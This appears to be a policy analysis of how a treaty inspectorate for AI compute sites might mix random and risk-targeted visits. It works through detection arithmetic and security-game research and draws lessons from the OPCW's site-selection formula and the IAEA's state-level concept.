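Suppose there is no for-cause reserve and the inspectorate splits its 20 visits equally between sites drawn by lot and targeted sites. On average, the lot draw includes one flagged site, three middle sites and six unflagged ones. The targeted visits cover the other nine flagged sites and one more middle site. Flagged sites then have a selection probability of 100%, middle sites 13.3% and unflagged sites 10%. Expected detection is 0.8 × (50% × 100% + 30% × 13.3% + 20% × 10%), or 44.8%, and lowest-site detection is 8.0%.

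The inspectorate could reverse the order, targeting the ten flagged sites first and then drawing ten of the other 90 by lot. Each of those 90 would have an 11.1% chance of selection, which would raise the chance for the unflagged sites but lower it for the middle ones. Expected detection would be 44.4%, and the lowest chance of detection at any site would be 8.9%.

These differences are too small to settle the matter, but drawing the random sites first has two other advantages. It gives the inspectorate a random sample of all declared sites, including flagged ones. If the draw excludes flagged sites, targeted visits can fill that gap only if there are enough of them to reach every flagged site. Drawing from the full list also lets governments check that list without learning anything about the scores. A list of only the 90 unflagged sites would reveal, before inspectors arrive, which ten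 the inspectorate suspects.

### What each floor costs

The table shows the highest expected detection possible with each floor.

| Floor | Flagged sites | Middle sites | Unflagged sites | Expected detection | Lowest-site detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 33.3% | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| 10% | 100% | 13.3% | 10% | 44.8% | 8% |
| 11.1% | 100% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 44.4% | 8.9% |
| 15% | 65% | 15% | 15% | 32% | 12% |
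| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 16% | 16% |

Raising the floor from 0 to 10% lowers expected detection by 3.2 points, and raising it from 10% to 15% lowers it by another 12.8. Until the floor reaches 11.1%, the added visits to unflagged sites come from middle sites, where visits were unlikely to find the violation. Each one-point increase moves 0.6 of a visit and lowers expected detection by 0.32 points. At 11.1%, the middle sites are also at the floor, so the visits for any further increase have to come from flagged sites. Each additional point then lowers expected detection by 3.2 points, ten times as much.

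The floor starts to take visits from flagged sites once it exceeds the number of visits left after covering every flagged site, divided by the number of other sites. With 20 visits, ten flagged sites and 90 others, that threshold is (20 − 10) ÷ 90, or 11.1%. If 15 of the 100 sites were flagged, it would be 5.9%, so when an inspectorate flags many sites, even a modest floor will reduce its coverage of them. With 25 visits and ten flagged sites, the threshold would be 16.7%.

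Whether the 10% floor is worthwhile depends on how many violators adapt to the inspection pattern. Among violators who do not adapt, a draw with the floor detects 3.2 percentage points fewer violations than ranked selection. Among those who do, it detects 8% of violations and ranked selection detects none. Overall, the draw with the floor detects more than ranked selection once about 29% of violators adapt, and more than a uniform draw until about 78% do.

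The 29% figure is the same for any floor up to 11.1%, because the losses and gains from a floor grow in proportion. If the inspectorate believes the share of adaptive violators is between 29% and 80%, the best floor is 11.1%. Below 29%, the best draw has no floor, and above 80%, a uniform draw is best. A 10% floor is almost as good as 11.1%, and it requires a whole number of random visits.

The earlier proportional draw is equivalent to a floor of 6.7% in this example, since it also covers every flagged site. But its minimum depends on the scores. If new evidence cut one unflagged site's probability of violation to 0.1%, that site's chance of selection would fall to about 2%. A random floor stays at 10% even if the scores change, so the inspectorate can promise it in a treaty.

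### Choosing a floor from a detection target

Negotiators may find it easier to agree on how quickly inspectors should find a hidden violation than on a selection probability. Suppose a violation stays at one unflagged site for years, and an inspection of that site would find it 80% of the time. With a 10% floor on the annual chance of selection, inspectors have an 8% chance of finding the violation each year, and a 34% chance (1 − 0.92⁵) within five years. Raising the five-year chance to 50% requires a floor of about 16%.

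With 20 visits, a 16% minimum chance for every site would reduce expected detection to about 28%. With 25 visits, the inspectorate could keep that minimum and still visit every flagged site. Negotiators would do better to seek five more visits than to argue over how to divide 20.

The 34% figure holds if the inspectorate makes a new draw each year and each visit has an 80% chance of finding the violation, regardless of earlier visits. If inspectors who missed the violation once always missed it again, the figure would fall only to 33%, because few sites would be drawn twice in five years.

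The inspectorate could raise the figure to 40% by leaving out sites it had already drawn. However, a site drawn in the first year would then face no random visits until the cycle ended, and a violator could move the violation to that site. Drawing from all sites each time is safer unless the violation is very hard to move.

A violator may instead spread the work over ten unflagged sites. If a visit to any of them can expose the violation, the chance of finding it within a year is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. This treats each site as having its own lottery and 80% find rate, both independent of the other sites. If inspectors draw exactly ten different sites, the figure rises to 58%. If the same concealment method would fool inspectors at all ten of the violator's sites or at none, the figure is about 54%.

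Smaller pieces of a violation may also be harder to recognize. If the find rate at each of the ten sites were 40%, the chance of detection would drop to about 34%. The floor still protects much better against a violation that needs many sites than against one that fits in a single building.

A floor can also be set to deter violations. Under the formula from the inspection game, a 10% floor deters a violation with a gain of 1 only if the violator would lose at least 11.5 by being caught. For a gain of 4, the loss would have to be at least 46.

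The number of declared sites limits all these targets. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a state would have to declare as few as three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building as a cluster, so a large country might declare thousands of sites. With 1,000 declared sites, a 10% floor would take 100 visits a year, and 20 visits could guarantee each site at most a 2% chance. A treaty with such a low threshold would need a lower floor for its smallest sites, or would have to check most of them remotely. It should also state the floor as a probability, because with a fixed number of random visits, each site's chance of being visited falls as the list grows.

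### Whether the floor wastes visits

One objection to a floor is that it sends inspectors to sites of little use to a violator. In the game where an undetected violation is worth 10 at a flagged site, 4 at a middle site and 1 at an unflagged site, ORIGAMI left the unflagged sites uninspected and held the violator's best payoff to 2.82. A 5% floor at the 60 unflagged sites takes three visits from the other groups and raises the violator's best payoff to 3.11. The inspectorate gains nothing in return, because the violator would not have chosen an unflagged site.

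This objection is correct if the inspectorate knows the values, but it can only estimate them. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* shows how to plan with a range of values for each site. The method first calculates a payoff the attacker can be sure of getting somewhere, even if every site's value is at the bottom of its range. Any site that could give the attacker more than this at the top of its range is a possible target. The defender must then cover that site well enough that an attack there would be tolerable or the attacker would prefer to go elsewhere.

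Suppose an unflagged site may be worth anything from 1 to 4, and the inspectorate loses whatever the violator gains. ORIGAMI's original plan guarantees the violator 2.82, and any unflagged site could be worth more than that, so every one is a possible target. To protect against the worst case, the inspectorate has to use ORIGAMI's plan for unflagged sites worth 4, which selects each of them with 13% probability. This holds the violator's payoff to 3.57 whatever the true value within the range.

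In simulated games, *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* found that planning for ranges lowered the defender's payoff only slightly when the original estimates were correct. A plan that treated average values as exact did very poorly in every test with uncertain values. Planning for ranges does more harm in the running example, where it raises the violator's payoff from 2.82 to 3.57 for no benefit if unflagged sites really are worth only 1.

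A less cautious way to handle uncertain payoffs is to minimize regret, an approach described in the survey *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016). Regret is the difference between a plan's result and the result of the best plan the defender could have made knowing the true payoffs. The defender chooses the plan with the smallest worst-case regret.

| Floor at unflagged sites | Violator's payoff if they are worth 1 | If they are worth 4 | Largest regret |
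|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.82 | 4.00 | 0.43 |
| 5% | 3.11 | 3.84 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 3.39 | 3.68 | 0.56 |
| 13.3% | 3.57 | 3.57 | 0.75 |

The best floor by this measure is about 4.8%, and a 10% floor is worse than none. But if an unflagged site could be worth as much as 10, the best floor would be about 17%. The choice therefore depends on how damaging a violation at a small site could plausibly be. If an inspectorate can rule out large violations at these sites, it should keep the floor near 5%. Otherwise, it has good reason to choose 10% or more.

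A violator may also misjudge which site is best for it. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, studied a defender who assumes that the attacker may choose any option close to its best one, including the one that hurts the defender most. As the attacker's possible error grows, the payoff the defender can guarantee falls toward what it could secure against an attacker who might do anything. In one game they constructed, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the plans designed for a perfect attacker and for an arbitrary one both did at least 0.25 worse than a plan designed for small mistakes. This supports looking for a design between the two extremes, though it doesn't show that the best one is a minimum chance for every site.

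*Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) also provides evidence against spreading visits too widely. It modeled two patrols protecting ten areas, using 1,592 recorded elephant locations from Lobéké National Park. More risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more areas, but the best patrol plan concentrated on the areas where elephants appeared most often. An inspectorate that finds violations at many kinds of sites should therefore still consider how much harm a violation at each could do, rather than inspect them all equally.

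The inspectorate may not know whether violators can observe its pattern. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) found that, under a natural restriction on the game, the best plan against an attacker who watches first is also a sound choice against one who can't watch but reasons about what the defender will do. In experiments, this no longer held when the attacker could attack several targets, so the finding is less reliable against a government that can divide a training run among ten sites.

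If two rival powers each run their own inspections, their plans also affect each other. Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, found that with several defenders, slight errors about the attacker's values can change the defenders' results dramatically. Plans built to withstand such errors can leave the defenders substantially better off. Two inspectorates might also each leave the unflagged sites to the other, which a shared minimum chance of inspection for every site would prevent.

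The floor gives only modest protection when the risk scores are wrong. In the earlier example of misleading scores, where the unflagged group had a 68% chance of holding the violation, ranked selection detected 9.6% of violations and a uniform draw detected 16%, while the mixed design with a 10% floor would detect 10.2%. In that case, random visits are more useful for showing the inspectorate that its scores are wrong than for detecting additional violations.

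The minimum chance works better against planted signals. The ten decoy sites would keep a violating middle site from being inspected at all under ranked selection, but would only lower its chance of inspection from 13.3% to 10% under the mixed design.

### How the floor can fail in practice

If managers diverted five of the ten random visits to urgent cases in a busy year, the minimum chance of inspection would drop to 5%, and the chance of detecting a violation at a site with that minimum would drop to 4%. A government that knew this could plant enough false alarms to create a busy year, then begin its violation at an unflagged site. The usual calculation of expected detection doesn't account for violators who adapt in this way. It makes random visits look like the easiest to cut, because canceling one lowers expected detection by about half a percentage point, compared with nearly two for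 a targeted visit.

Urgent cases beyond the reserve should therefore replace the lowest-ranked targeted visits. This rarely lowers expected detection, since a site that justifies a for-cause visit is usually much more suspicious than the site it replaces. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body may change certain limits immediately if delay would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Cuts to the floor in a real emergency could follow the same rule, so that the floor returns after thirty days unless the Council approves the cut.

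Managers may also override the draw, for example when it picks a remote commercial site that inspectors visited last year and another site seems more interesting. If managers replaced half of the unflagged sites drawn, choosing which ones at random, the real floor for those sites would fall from 10% to 5%. Sites that managers always replaced would have no floor. Visit records would not reveal this quickly, because even a site with a 10% chance of inspection each year has about a 35% chance of going unvisited for ten years.

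The inspectorate can make the draw checkable without revealing it in advance:

1. It chooses a secret number and publishes a digital fingerprint of it, which doesn't reveal the number but would expose any later change.
2. The inspected state then supplies a number of its own.
3. A published formula combines the two numbers and picks the random sites. The inspectorate can't steer the result because it fixed its number first, and the state can't predict it because it doesn't know the inspectorate's number.
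4. At the end of the year, the inspectorate reveals its number, and the state repeats the calculation and compares the result with the visits.

Once the state knows which visits were chosen by lot, it also knows that the others were targeted or for-cause, which could expose informants. An inspectorate worried about this could show the calculation to a trusted auditor instead. In either case, it should mix random and targeted visits throughout the year so that operators can't tell from the date which kind to expect.

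A third danger is that inspectors treat random visits as a formality. Suppose teams spend less time on these visits and their chance of finding a violation that is present falls from 80% to 40%. The published floor is still 10%, but the chance of detecting a violation at a site on the floor drops from 8% to 4%, and expected detection drops from 44.8% to 40.8%. The inspectorate would have to double the floor to restore the 8%.

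A quick visit that only compares serial-number stickers with a list could miss servers that have been replaced with replicas. Avellar describes a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already left. During an inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar recommends checking the credentials of company representatives against names submitted in advance, testing whether the equipment works, and examining the labels for tampering.

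Random visits should include all the standard checks and get the same staff time as routine targeted visits. Where possible, the inspectorate should not tell the team whether it chose the site at random or by risk score. It will sometimes have to, because inspectors following up a tip about a particular room need to know which room. In those cases, it can share the tip after the team finishes the standard checks, unless the delay would give the operator time to move the evidence.

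## How the chemical weapons and nuclear inspectorates settled the question

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has for years combined random selection with risk scores to choose which "other chemical production facilities" to inspect, and it publishes both its formula and its results. These facilities make organic chemicals that are not on the treaty's three lists, or schedules, of dangerous substances. At the end of 2024, member states had 4,441 such sites open to inspection. OPCW (2025) reported inspecting 137 of them that year, or 3%. At that rate, the average site would be inspected about once every 32 years.

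Much of the targeting happens before this draw, when the treaty sorts sites into categories. In 2024 inspectors visited 39% of the sites that handle Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous list, 18% of those on Schedule 2 and 3% of those on Schedule 3. A Schedule 1 facility was therefore about thirteen times as likely to get a visit as an ordinary factory. But CBW Events, in its coverage of the treaty's 2013 review conference, pointed out that many ordinary factories could make listed chemicals with little or no adaptation. It described a tension between ranking sites by the danger of their chemicals and spreading inspections of ordinary factories across countries.

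### What the treaty requires

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW's secretariat, its permanent staff, to select these factories at random. It names three factors for weighting the selection: equitable geographic distribution, the information the secretariat holds about each site, and proposals from member states. The secretariat's current method uses the first two.

It leaves out proposals because the states never agreed on how to make them. The convention required them to decide this in the third year after it entered into force in 1997. They still had no agreement in 2011, so the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) described the new selection method as an interim measure. The OPCW still called it interim in 2023.

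The OPCW gives no further explanation, but a proposal to inspect a factory in another country is close to an accusation, without the political consequences of a formal challenge inspection. A few governments acting together could also have a large effect on which sites are chosen. If proposals made up a third of the weight in a draw of 137 sites, 80 states had an equal say, and ten of them named the same five factories, each of the five would have about a 68% chance of inspection, compared with an average of 3%. Governments with large chemical industries would have good reason to resist this, even if they had nothing to hide.

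### From equal chances for states to a single draw

Inspections of these factories began in 2000. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015) described the early selection method. The secretariat first drew a state, with the same probability for every state, and then drew a site within it. A site was therefore much more likely to be selected if its state had few others. With 80 states, a state's only site would have a 1.25% chance on each draw, while each site in a state with 500 would have a 0.0025% chance.

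In 2007 the secretariat announced a method that drew sites directly, and used it for inspections from 2008 to 2011. A site's chance of selection depended on how many sites its state had declared and on a score for the site's relevance to the treaty. States with more sites, or more relevant ones, could expect more inspections.

Member states soon wanted stronger targeting. The 2008 review conference called it desirable to direct inspections toward more relevant facilities, and the OPCW's Executive Council repeated the point in 2010. Two ambassadors then led consultations and recommended a change that would not require states to declare anything new. The secretariat simulated several options and began applying the resulting change in January 2012.

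### The 2012 method, step by step

**Scoring.** The secretariat calculates a relevance score, called A15, for each site:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Possible values | Example site |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Plants on the site making the relevant organic chemicals | The number of plants | 4 |
| M | Annual production | 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, otherwise 1 | 3 |
| G | Main product group | 1, 3 or 7 | 7 |
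| P | Whether any plant makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 7 if so, otherwise 1 | 7 |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if none in ten years, otherwise years since the visit ÷ 10 | 1 |

The example site makes pesticides, which are in a product group with the highest value. Its four plants contribute 4^1.5, or 8, so its score is 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1, or 1,176. Without the phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine chemistry that many chemical weapons share, the score would be 168. A site with one plant, no inspection in the past ten years and the lowest value for every other factor scores 1. Production above 10,000 tonnes lowers the score, presumably because the largest sites tend to make bulk products on equipment that would be hard to convert.

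All of these factors except the inspection date describe what a site could do, and none is evidence that it has done anything wrong. When the secretariat revised the product groups in 2011, it had no list of violators to learn from, so it set the new values to match how relevant inspectors had found sites to be. A15 is therefore closer to a measure of capability than to the probability of a violation.

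For each state, the secretariat divides the sites it has never inspected into thirds by score. The top thirds from all states go into pool A, the middle thirds into pool B and the bottom thirds into pool C. Sites it has already inspected go into pool D.

**Dividing the visits.** Pool D gets a set share of the year's visits, which was 5% from 2005 to 2011 and had reached 20% by 2015. Pool A gets 85% of the remaining visits, pool B 10% and pool C 5%. For 2015 the OPCW had 169 visits and used 34 for repeat inspections. The remaining 135 split into about 115 for pool A, 13 or 14 for pool B and 7 for pool C.

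**Calculating each site's chance.** Within a pool, a state receives geographic points for its number of sites, n, and technical points for their total score, S:

- geographic points = 1 + √n ÷ 2
- technical points = 1 + √S ÷ 2

The secretariat divides each figure by the total for all states in the pool and averages the two shares. The average is the chance that each draw picks a site in that state. The state's sites split the geographic part of that chance equally and the technical part in proportion to their scores.

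The square roots here apply to whole states, whereas Press's rule applies them to individual suspects. They keep countries with large chemical industries from receiving nearly all the visits. Suppose a pool contained only two states, a large one with 100 sites scoring 200 each and a small one with four sites scoring 5 each.

| | Large state | Small state |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic points | 6 | 2 |
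| Technical points | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Share of geographic points | 75% | 25% |
| Share of technical points | 95.7% | 4.3% |
| State's chance on each draw | 85.3% | 14.7% |
| Each site's chance on each draw | 0.85% | 3.7% |

The large state has 96% of the sites and receives about 85% of the draws. But a site in the small state is more than four times as likely to be drawn as one in the large state, although its score is only a fortieth as high.

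The Chemical Weapons Convention allows at most two inspections of any one site in a year. It also limits each state's combined yearly inspections of ordinary factories and Schedule 3 sites to three plus 5% of the sites declared in those two categories, up to a maximum of 20. A state with 100 such sites can therefore receive eight inspections, and a state with 340 or more can receive 20. When a state reaches its limit, the secretariat gives the extra visits to other states in the order of the draw.

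According to Gulay and Forman, staff simulate the selection several times, check how the results fall across pools and countries, and correct errors in the data. They then freeze the data, and the Director-General runs the program that makes the official draw. Freezing the data stops anyone from adjusting a site's score once the result is known, but it does not prove to an outside government that nobody ran the program twice and kept the result they liked better. The two-number scheme described earlier would provide that proof.

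### Targeting and deterrence in the 85, 10 and 5% split

The OPCW described the split among the three pools as a balance between targeting inspections and deterring violations. Pool A is for targeting. Pools B and C are meant to give low-scoring sites some chance of a visit, which is also the purpose of a random floor, although the OPCW does not guarantee any site a minimum chance.

If there were 3,000 uninspected sites, with 1,000 in each pool, the visits for 2015 would have given the average pool A site an 11.5% chance of selection and the average pool C site a 0.7% chance. At that rate, a pool C site would wait about 150 years for an inspection. If an inspection has an 80% chance of finding a violation, the formula from the inspection game implies that a 0.7% chance of selection deters a violator only if the loss from being caught would be more than 180 times the gain from the violation.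 The loss might be that large for the use of nerve gas, but not for a lesser breach at a low-scoring factory, where the inspectorate must rely on the owner's honesty or on someone else noticing.

Within each state's part of a pool, the geographic half of the formula sets a second, stronger limit on how far a low score can reduce a site's chance of selection. If a state's geographic and technical shares are equal, a site with a score close to zero still has about half the chance of a site with the state's average score.

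### What the method delivered

The OPCW reports to member states on the method's performance. According to its *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), sites scoring 100 or more made up 22% of those open to inspection and 40% of those planned for inspection in 2022. These high-relevance sites were therefore about 2.4 times as likely as other sites to be in the plan. In 2021, they made up 37% of the sites planned for inspection and the same 22% of those open to it, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022).

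These figures count planned inspections. The Covid-19 pandemic stopped most visits in 2020 and 2021, and the 2022 analysis covers 162 selected sites although that year's budget paid for only 110. This matters little for judging the selection rule, because the computer had already selected the sites, but it means the figures don't show how many sites inspectors visited.

The targeting is weaker than the secretariat first expected. In 2011 it forecast that 54% of visits would go to sites scoring at least 100, assuming that 15% of all visits were repeats. The shortfall is probably because each inspected site moves from pool A to pool D, and the sites that replace it in the top third of a state's list tend to have lower scores.

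If an AI inspectorate favored flagged sites as weakly as the OPCW's overall figures imply, each of the ten flagged sites in the running example would have about a 42% chance of selection, and each of the other 90 about an 18% chance. Expected detection would be 23.7%, compared with 16% for a uniform draw and 44.8% for the mixed design with a 10% floor. Lowest-site detection would be 14.1%, much closer to the uniform draw's 16% than to the mixed design's 8%.

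The geographic results were also mixed. Under a 2011 guideline, at least 50% of states with inspectable sites, and 60% if possible, should receive an inspection of some kind each year. The 2022 plan covered 42 of 79 states, or 53%, down from 56% in the previous year's plan. It would have needed six more states to reach 60%. States in the Asian group had 59% of the sites and 51% of the planned visits, while Eastern Europe had 4% of the sites and 8% of the planned visits.

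The caps explain part of the mismatch between the number of sites in a state and the number of visits it received. For 2022, the correlation between the two was 0.98 after the computer made its selection and 0.89 after the secretariat applied the caps. Chance also produces differences that a government might find hard to accept. States with 105 to 160 sites were due between two and nine inspections that year.

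OPCW reported that in 2024 member states were still consulting on how well the selection was working and how to assess risk among Schedule 2 sites. Inspectors recorded no uncertainties about compliance in that year's 200 industry inspections. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and more than half led inspectors to recommend that the state add information to its declaration. Because of errors in declarations, three visits were to factories that were not open to inspection.

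### Where the statistics fall short

The most damaging statistical criticism of the method comes from the secretariat itself, which concluded in its 2022 and 2023 reports that the A15 score had little or no effect on which sites the draw selected within a pool. The 2022 figures for pool A show this.

| Score | Share of pool A sites | Share of planned pool A inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 14% | 25% |
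| 10 to 99 | 49% | 33% |
| 100 or more | 37% | 42% |

The highest-scoring sites were selected slightly more often than their numbers alone would predict. But the lowest-scoring sites were about 1.6 times as likely to be selected as the highest-scoring ones. The same thing happened in 2021, when sites scoring below 10 were again 14% of pool A and accounted for 24% of the inspections planned there.

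The formula should favor high scores within any one state, so the most likely explanation is the difference between states. Small states have few sites, often with modest scores, and the geographic points and square roots raise each site's chance. In the two-state example, this effect made sites scoring 5 come up four times as often as sites scoring 200. Almost all of the targeting therefore comes from the pools, and the score matters most when the secretariat uses it to sort sites into thirds.

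Sorting sites within each state causes a further problem. A site's relevance is judged only against other sites in its own country, so a site scoring 8 can be in pool A if the others score lower, and a site scoring 80 can be in pool B if its country has many specialized chemical plants. Ranking all sites on a single list would fix this, but more visits would then go to the countries with the most advanced industries.

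The rounding rule can also put a site in the wrong pool. The secretariat rounds the size of a state's pool A to the nearest whole number, rounds pool B up and rounds pool C down. If a state has only one uninspected site left, that site goes in pool B, whatever its score. If that site were the pesticide factory that scored 1,176, it would share a tenth of the first-time visits with sites whose median score is 9. This is probably common, because in 2022 the median state had no sites in pool A, one in pool B and none in pool C.

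Those medians point to the method's largest long-term problem. Three quarters of the states had almost no uninspected sites left by 2022, and the OPCW expected another 15 to join them within a few years. Only four or five states would then have many uninspected sites. All first-time visits would have to go to those states, where the caps limit the total, and inspections everywhere else would depend on the share the secretariat gave to repeat visits.

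Giving priority to sites inspectors have never seen makes sense when the main purpose is to learn what each factory is, but it gives weaker protection against a factory that changes its behavior after the visit. In pool D, the last factor in the A15 score reduces a site's technical weight to a tenth of its full value in the year after an inspection, and to half after five years. Some governments had complained about frequent return visits, and in 2019 the secretariat made quick repeats even rarer.

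The 2023 report also contradicts itself. One passage describes the method as choosing relatively more low-relevance sites and fewer high-relevance ones, but the conclusion describes the opposite. High-relevance sites made up 22% of sites and received 40% of visits, which supports the conclusion, at least for that group.

### The dispute over the IAEA's state-level concept

The OPCW's member states argued mainly about how to weight sites. At the IAEA, the argument between about 2012 and 2014 was over whether inspectors could treat states differently.

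From the early 1990s the IAEA followed detailed criteria that set inspections according to the type of facility and the nuclear material in it, so similar reactors in different countries received much the same scrutiny. The approach was even-handed, but a large share of the effort went to Canada, Germany and Japan because they had large nuclear industries. It also kept inspectors' attention on declared material, although Iraq had shown that a state could build a weapons program at undeclared sites.

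The alternative, which the IAEA called the state-level concept, begins with the country as a whole. Analysts identify the technically plausible routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon. For example, it might divert spent fuel from a declared reactor to a hidden reprocessing plant, or build a secret enrichment plant. The analysts set goals for detecting activity along each route and choose inspections and other measures to meet them. Two states with identical reactors can receive different numbers of visits if one of them also has a reprocessing industry.

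In the 2000s the IAEA used this approach for states where it had concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. The dispute grew when the agency planned to extend the approach to all other states. In September 2012 its General Conference, the annual meeting of its members, asked the Director General to explain the concept to the Board of Governors. He submitted a report in August 2013, which left many of the critics unsatisfied, and a much longer supplement a year later.

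Russia led the objections, and Argentina, Brazil, Iran and other states also raised concerns. They feared that a system based on analysts' judgment would be less objective than one with fixed criteria. If two countries with similar facilities were treated differently, a government could no longer check whether the reason was technical or political. Some also suspected that the agency was trying to gain, through interpretation, the wider access that only the Additional Protocol, a separate and voluntary agreement, provides.

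The use of intelligence from other governments was especially contentious. In November 2011 the IAEA had published a detailed account of possible weapons work in Iran, drawing partly on information from more than ten member states. Iran called the evidence fabricated. Russia argued that material from intelligence services should not shape how inspectors treat a country, especially when that country could not see it and respond.

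In 2003 the IAEA examined documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger and found that they were forged. The episode showed that governments can pass on false evidence and that an inspectorate's experts can detect it. But the experts can examine a document only if the government provides the original rather than just describing it.

In its replies the IAEA maintained that the concept gave it no new legal powers. The standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, already lets the agency vary how often it makes routine inspections, based on factors that include the form of the nuclear material, the quality of the state's accounting system and the characteristics of the state's fuel cycle. It also lets the agency make some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

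The same agreement uses a square root to limit the inspection burden, much as the OPCW's formula does. For most plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the ceiling is 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the plant's nuclear material in effective kilograms. A plant with 400 effective kilograms can receive up to 600 inspector-days, and one with four times as much material can receive up to 1,200, only twice as many.

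To answer the charge of subjectivity, the agency listed six factors that could make one state's treatment differ from another's:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn about the state
- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical abilities
- the technical capabilities of its system for accounting for nuclear material
- the agency's ability to carry out particular measures there
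- the nature and scope of the state's cooperation with the agency
- the agency's past experience of inspecting the state

It also stated that identifying routes to a weapon involved no judgment about whether a government intended to take one. This reply was useful because it meant a state could receive extra inspections without being called a suspect. The reply is less convincing for the last two factors on the list, "cooperation" and "experience", which leave room for discretion. A government that has quarreled with inspectors may reasonably wonder how much its record counts.

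The agency conceded less on intelligence and did not accept a ban on its use. Its statute asks members to supply information that they judge helpful, and the agency argued that it had to consider all available information relevant to safeguards. It promised to check intelligence for reliability and compare it with other evidence.

In September 2014 the General Conference recorded a set of assurances. The concept would create no new rights or obligations for states or the agency. It would apply to all states, but only within each state's own agreement, and would not substitute for the Additional Protocol. The agency would consult closely with governments when developing and applying its approach to them, and would use safeguards information only for safeguards. The IAEA then continued to develop approaches for individual states. The critics had won written limits and a fuller explanation,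 but they had not stopped the agency from treating states differently or receiving intelligence.

### What carries over to AI sites

Both inspectorates found that states will accept unequal inspection if the reasons are technical and known in advance. An AI agreement could follow the OPCW by publishing a score based on declared facts such as the number and type of chips at a site, the speed of their connections and the available power. It could also follow the IAEA by analysing the routes a state could take to a prohibited training run, such as using a single site with 10,000 chips or linking ten smaller sites. The inspectorate could then justify extra visits to either kind of site without accusing anyone.

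A published capability score is also fairly hard to game, because an operator can usually lower it only by having less capability or by making a false declaration that inspectors could discover. But an owner could also lower some scores by redrawing a site boundary. Under A15, a site with four plants gets 8 from the first factor, while two sites with two plants each get 2.8 apiece. An AI score would need a rule that treats nearby buildings with a shared network as one site.

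The OPCW has left out state proposals entirely, and the IAEA accepts intelligence only as one input that its own staff must check, so neither precedent supports putting one government's accusations directly into a routine draw. But leaving tips out altogether would reduce detection. Suppose five of the ten flagged sites in the running example were flagged only because of tips, and would otherwise look like middle sites. With ten random and ten targeted visits, expected detection would fall from 44.8% to about 33%. The IAEA's compromise therefore seems the better model, provided the inspectorate can examine the underlying evidence and limits the effect of anything it can't corroborate.

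The OPCW's caps would be a poor fit for an agreement between two or three AI powers. They suit a treaty with 193 members, in which no government wants far more than its share of inspections. If the 100 sites in the running example belonged to one state, the cap would allow eight inspections a year instead of 20. A uniform draw would then have a 6.4% chance of detecting the violation, and even ranked selection would have only a 32% chance. An AI agreement should set its limits according to the number of visits it needs at each state's sites.

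Adjusting for geography could also do harm. Chemical factories are spread across 80 countries, and a treaty might lose the support of most of those countries if its inspectors never visited them. Advanced AI chips are far more concentrated. If one party had 90 of the 100 sites and another had ten, the OPCW's geographic points alone would give the smaller party 31% of the visits. Each of its sites would have about a 62% chance of inspection, compared with about 15% for each of the larger party's sites. That would be unfair to both parties, and a violator in the larger one would know that the risk of inspection at home was low.

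AI sites also change faster than chemical plants. A plant's equipment may stay much the same for decades, so what inspectors learn on a first visit remains useful, and the OPCW can reasonably put unvisited sites first. A data center's operator can replace its chips within a few years and change its workload overnight. An AI inspectorate should therefore keep recently visited sites in the draw at or near full weight, and recalculate scores whenever a state updates its declaration.

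The convention gave its members three years to agree on a rule for state proposals, but the secretariat was still using an interim method more than twenty years after that deadline. Inspections could go ahead because the convention already required random selection and named the other two factors. An AI treaty that postponed the choice of weights could face the same delay, so its text would need a default, such as a uniform draw, that applied until the parties agreed on weights.

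## Checking whether the weights work

The OPCW's figures show how often its formula selects high-scoring factories, but not whether those factories are more likely to break the rules. An AI inspectorate would begin with expert guesses about how much weight to give a power anomaly or a tip, and would want to replace them with evidence. Most of that evidence would come from its own inspections, which cover only the sites it selects.

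### How a score confirms itself

Suppose 10% of declared sites have an unexplained gap in their chip register each year, and the gaps are equally common among flagged, middle and unflagged sites. An inspectorate that uses ranked selection visits all ten flagged sites and ten of the 30 middle sites every year. If inspectors notice every gap, after five years they will have recorded about five at flagged sites, five at middle sites and none at unflagged sites. That is one gap for every two flagged sites and one for every six middle sites, so the score seems to predict gaps even though it is unrelated to them. If past gaps add to a site's score, the flagged sites stay at the top of the list, and inspectors go back and record more.

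Counting gaps per visit removes part of the error. Inspectors found gaps on 10% of their 50 visits to flagged sites and 10% of their 50 visits to middle sites, so the flagged sites are no worse. But the inspectors never visited an unflagged site, and no statistical correction can supply the gap rate for those sites.

### Comparing random visits with targeted ones

Random visits break the loop because the sites are chosen without regard to their scores. With ten random and ten targeted visits a year, inspectors make 50 of each in five years. About five of the random visits go to flagged sites, 15 to middle sites and 30 to unflagged ones, while nearly all the targeted visits go to flagged sites. The inspectorate can compare how often inspectors find something on each kind of visit.

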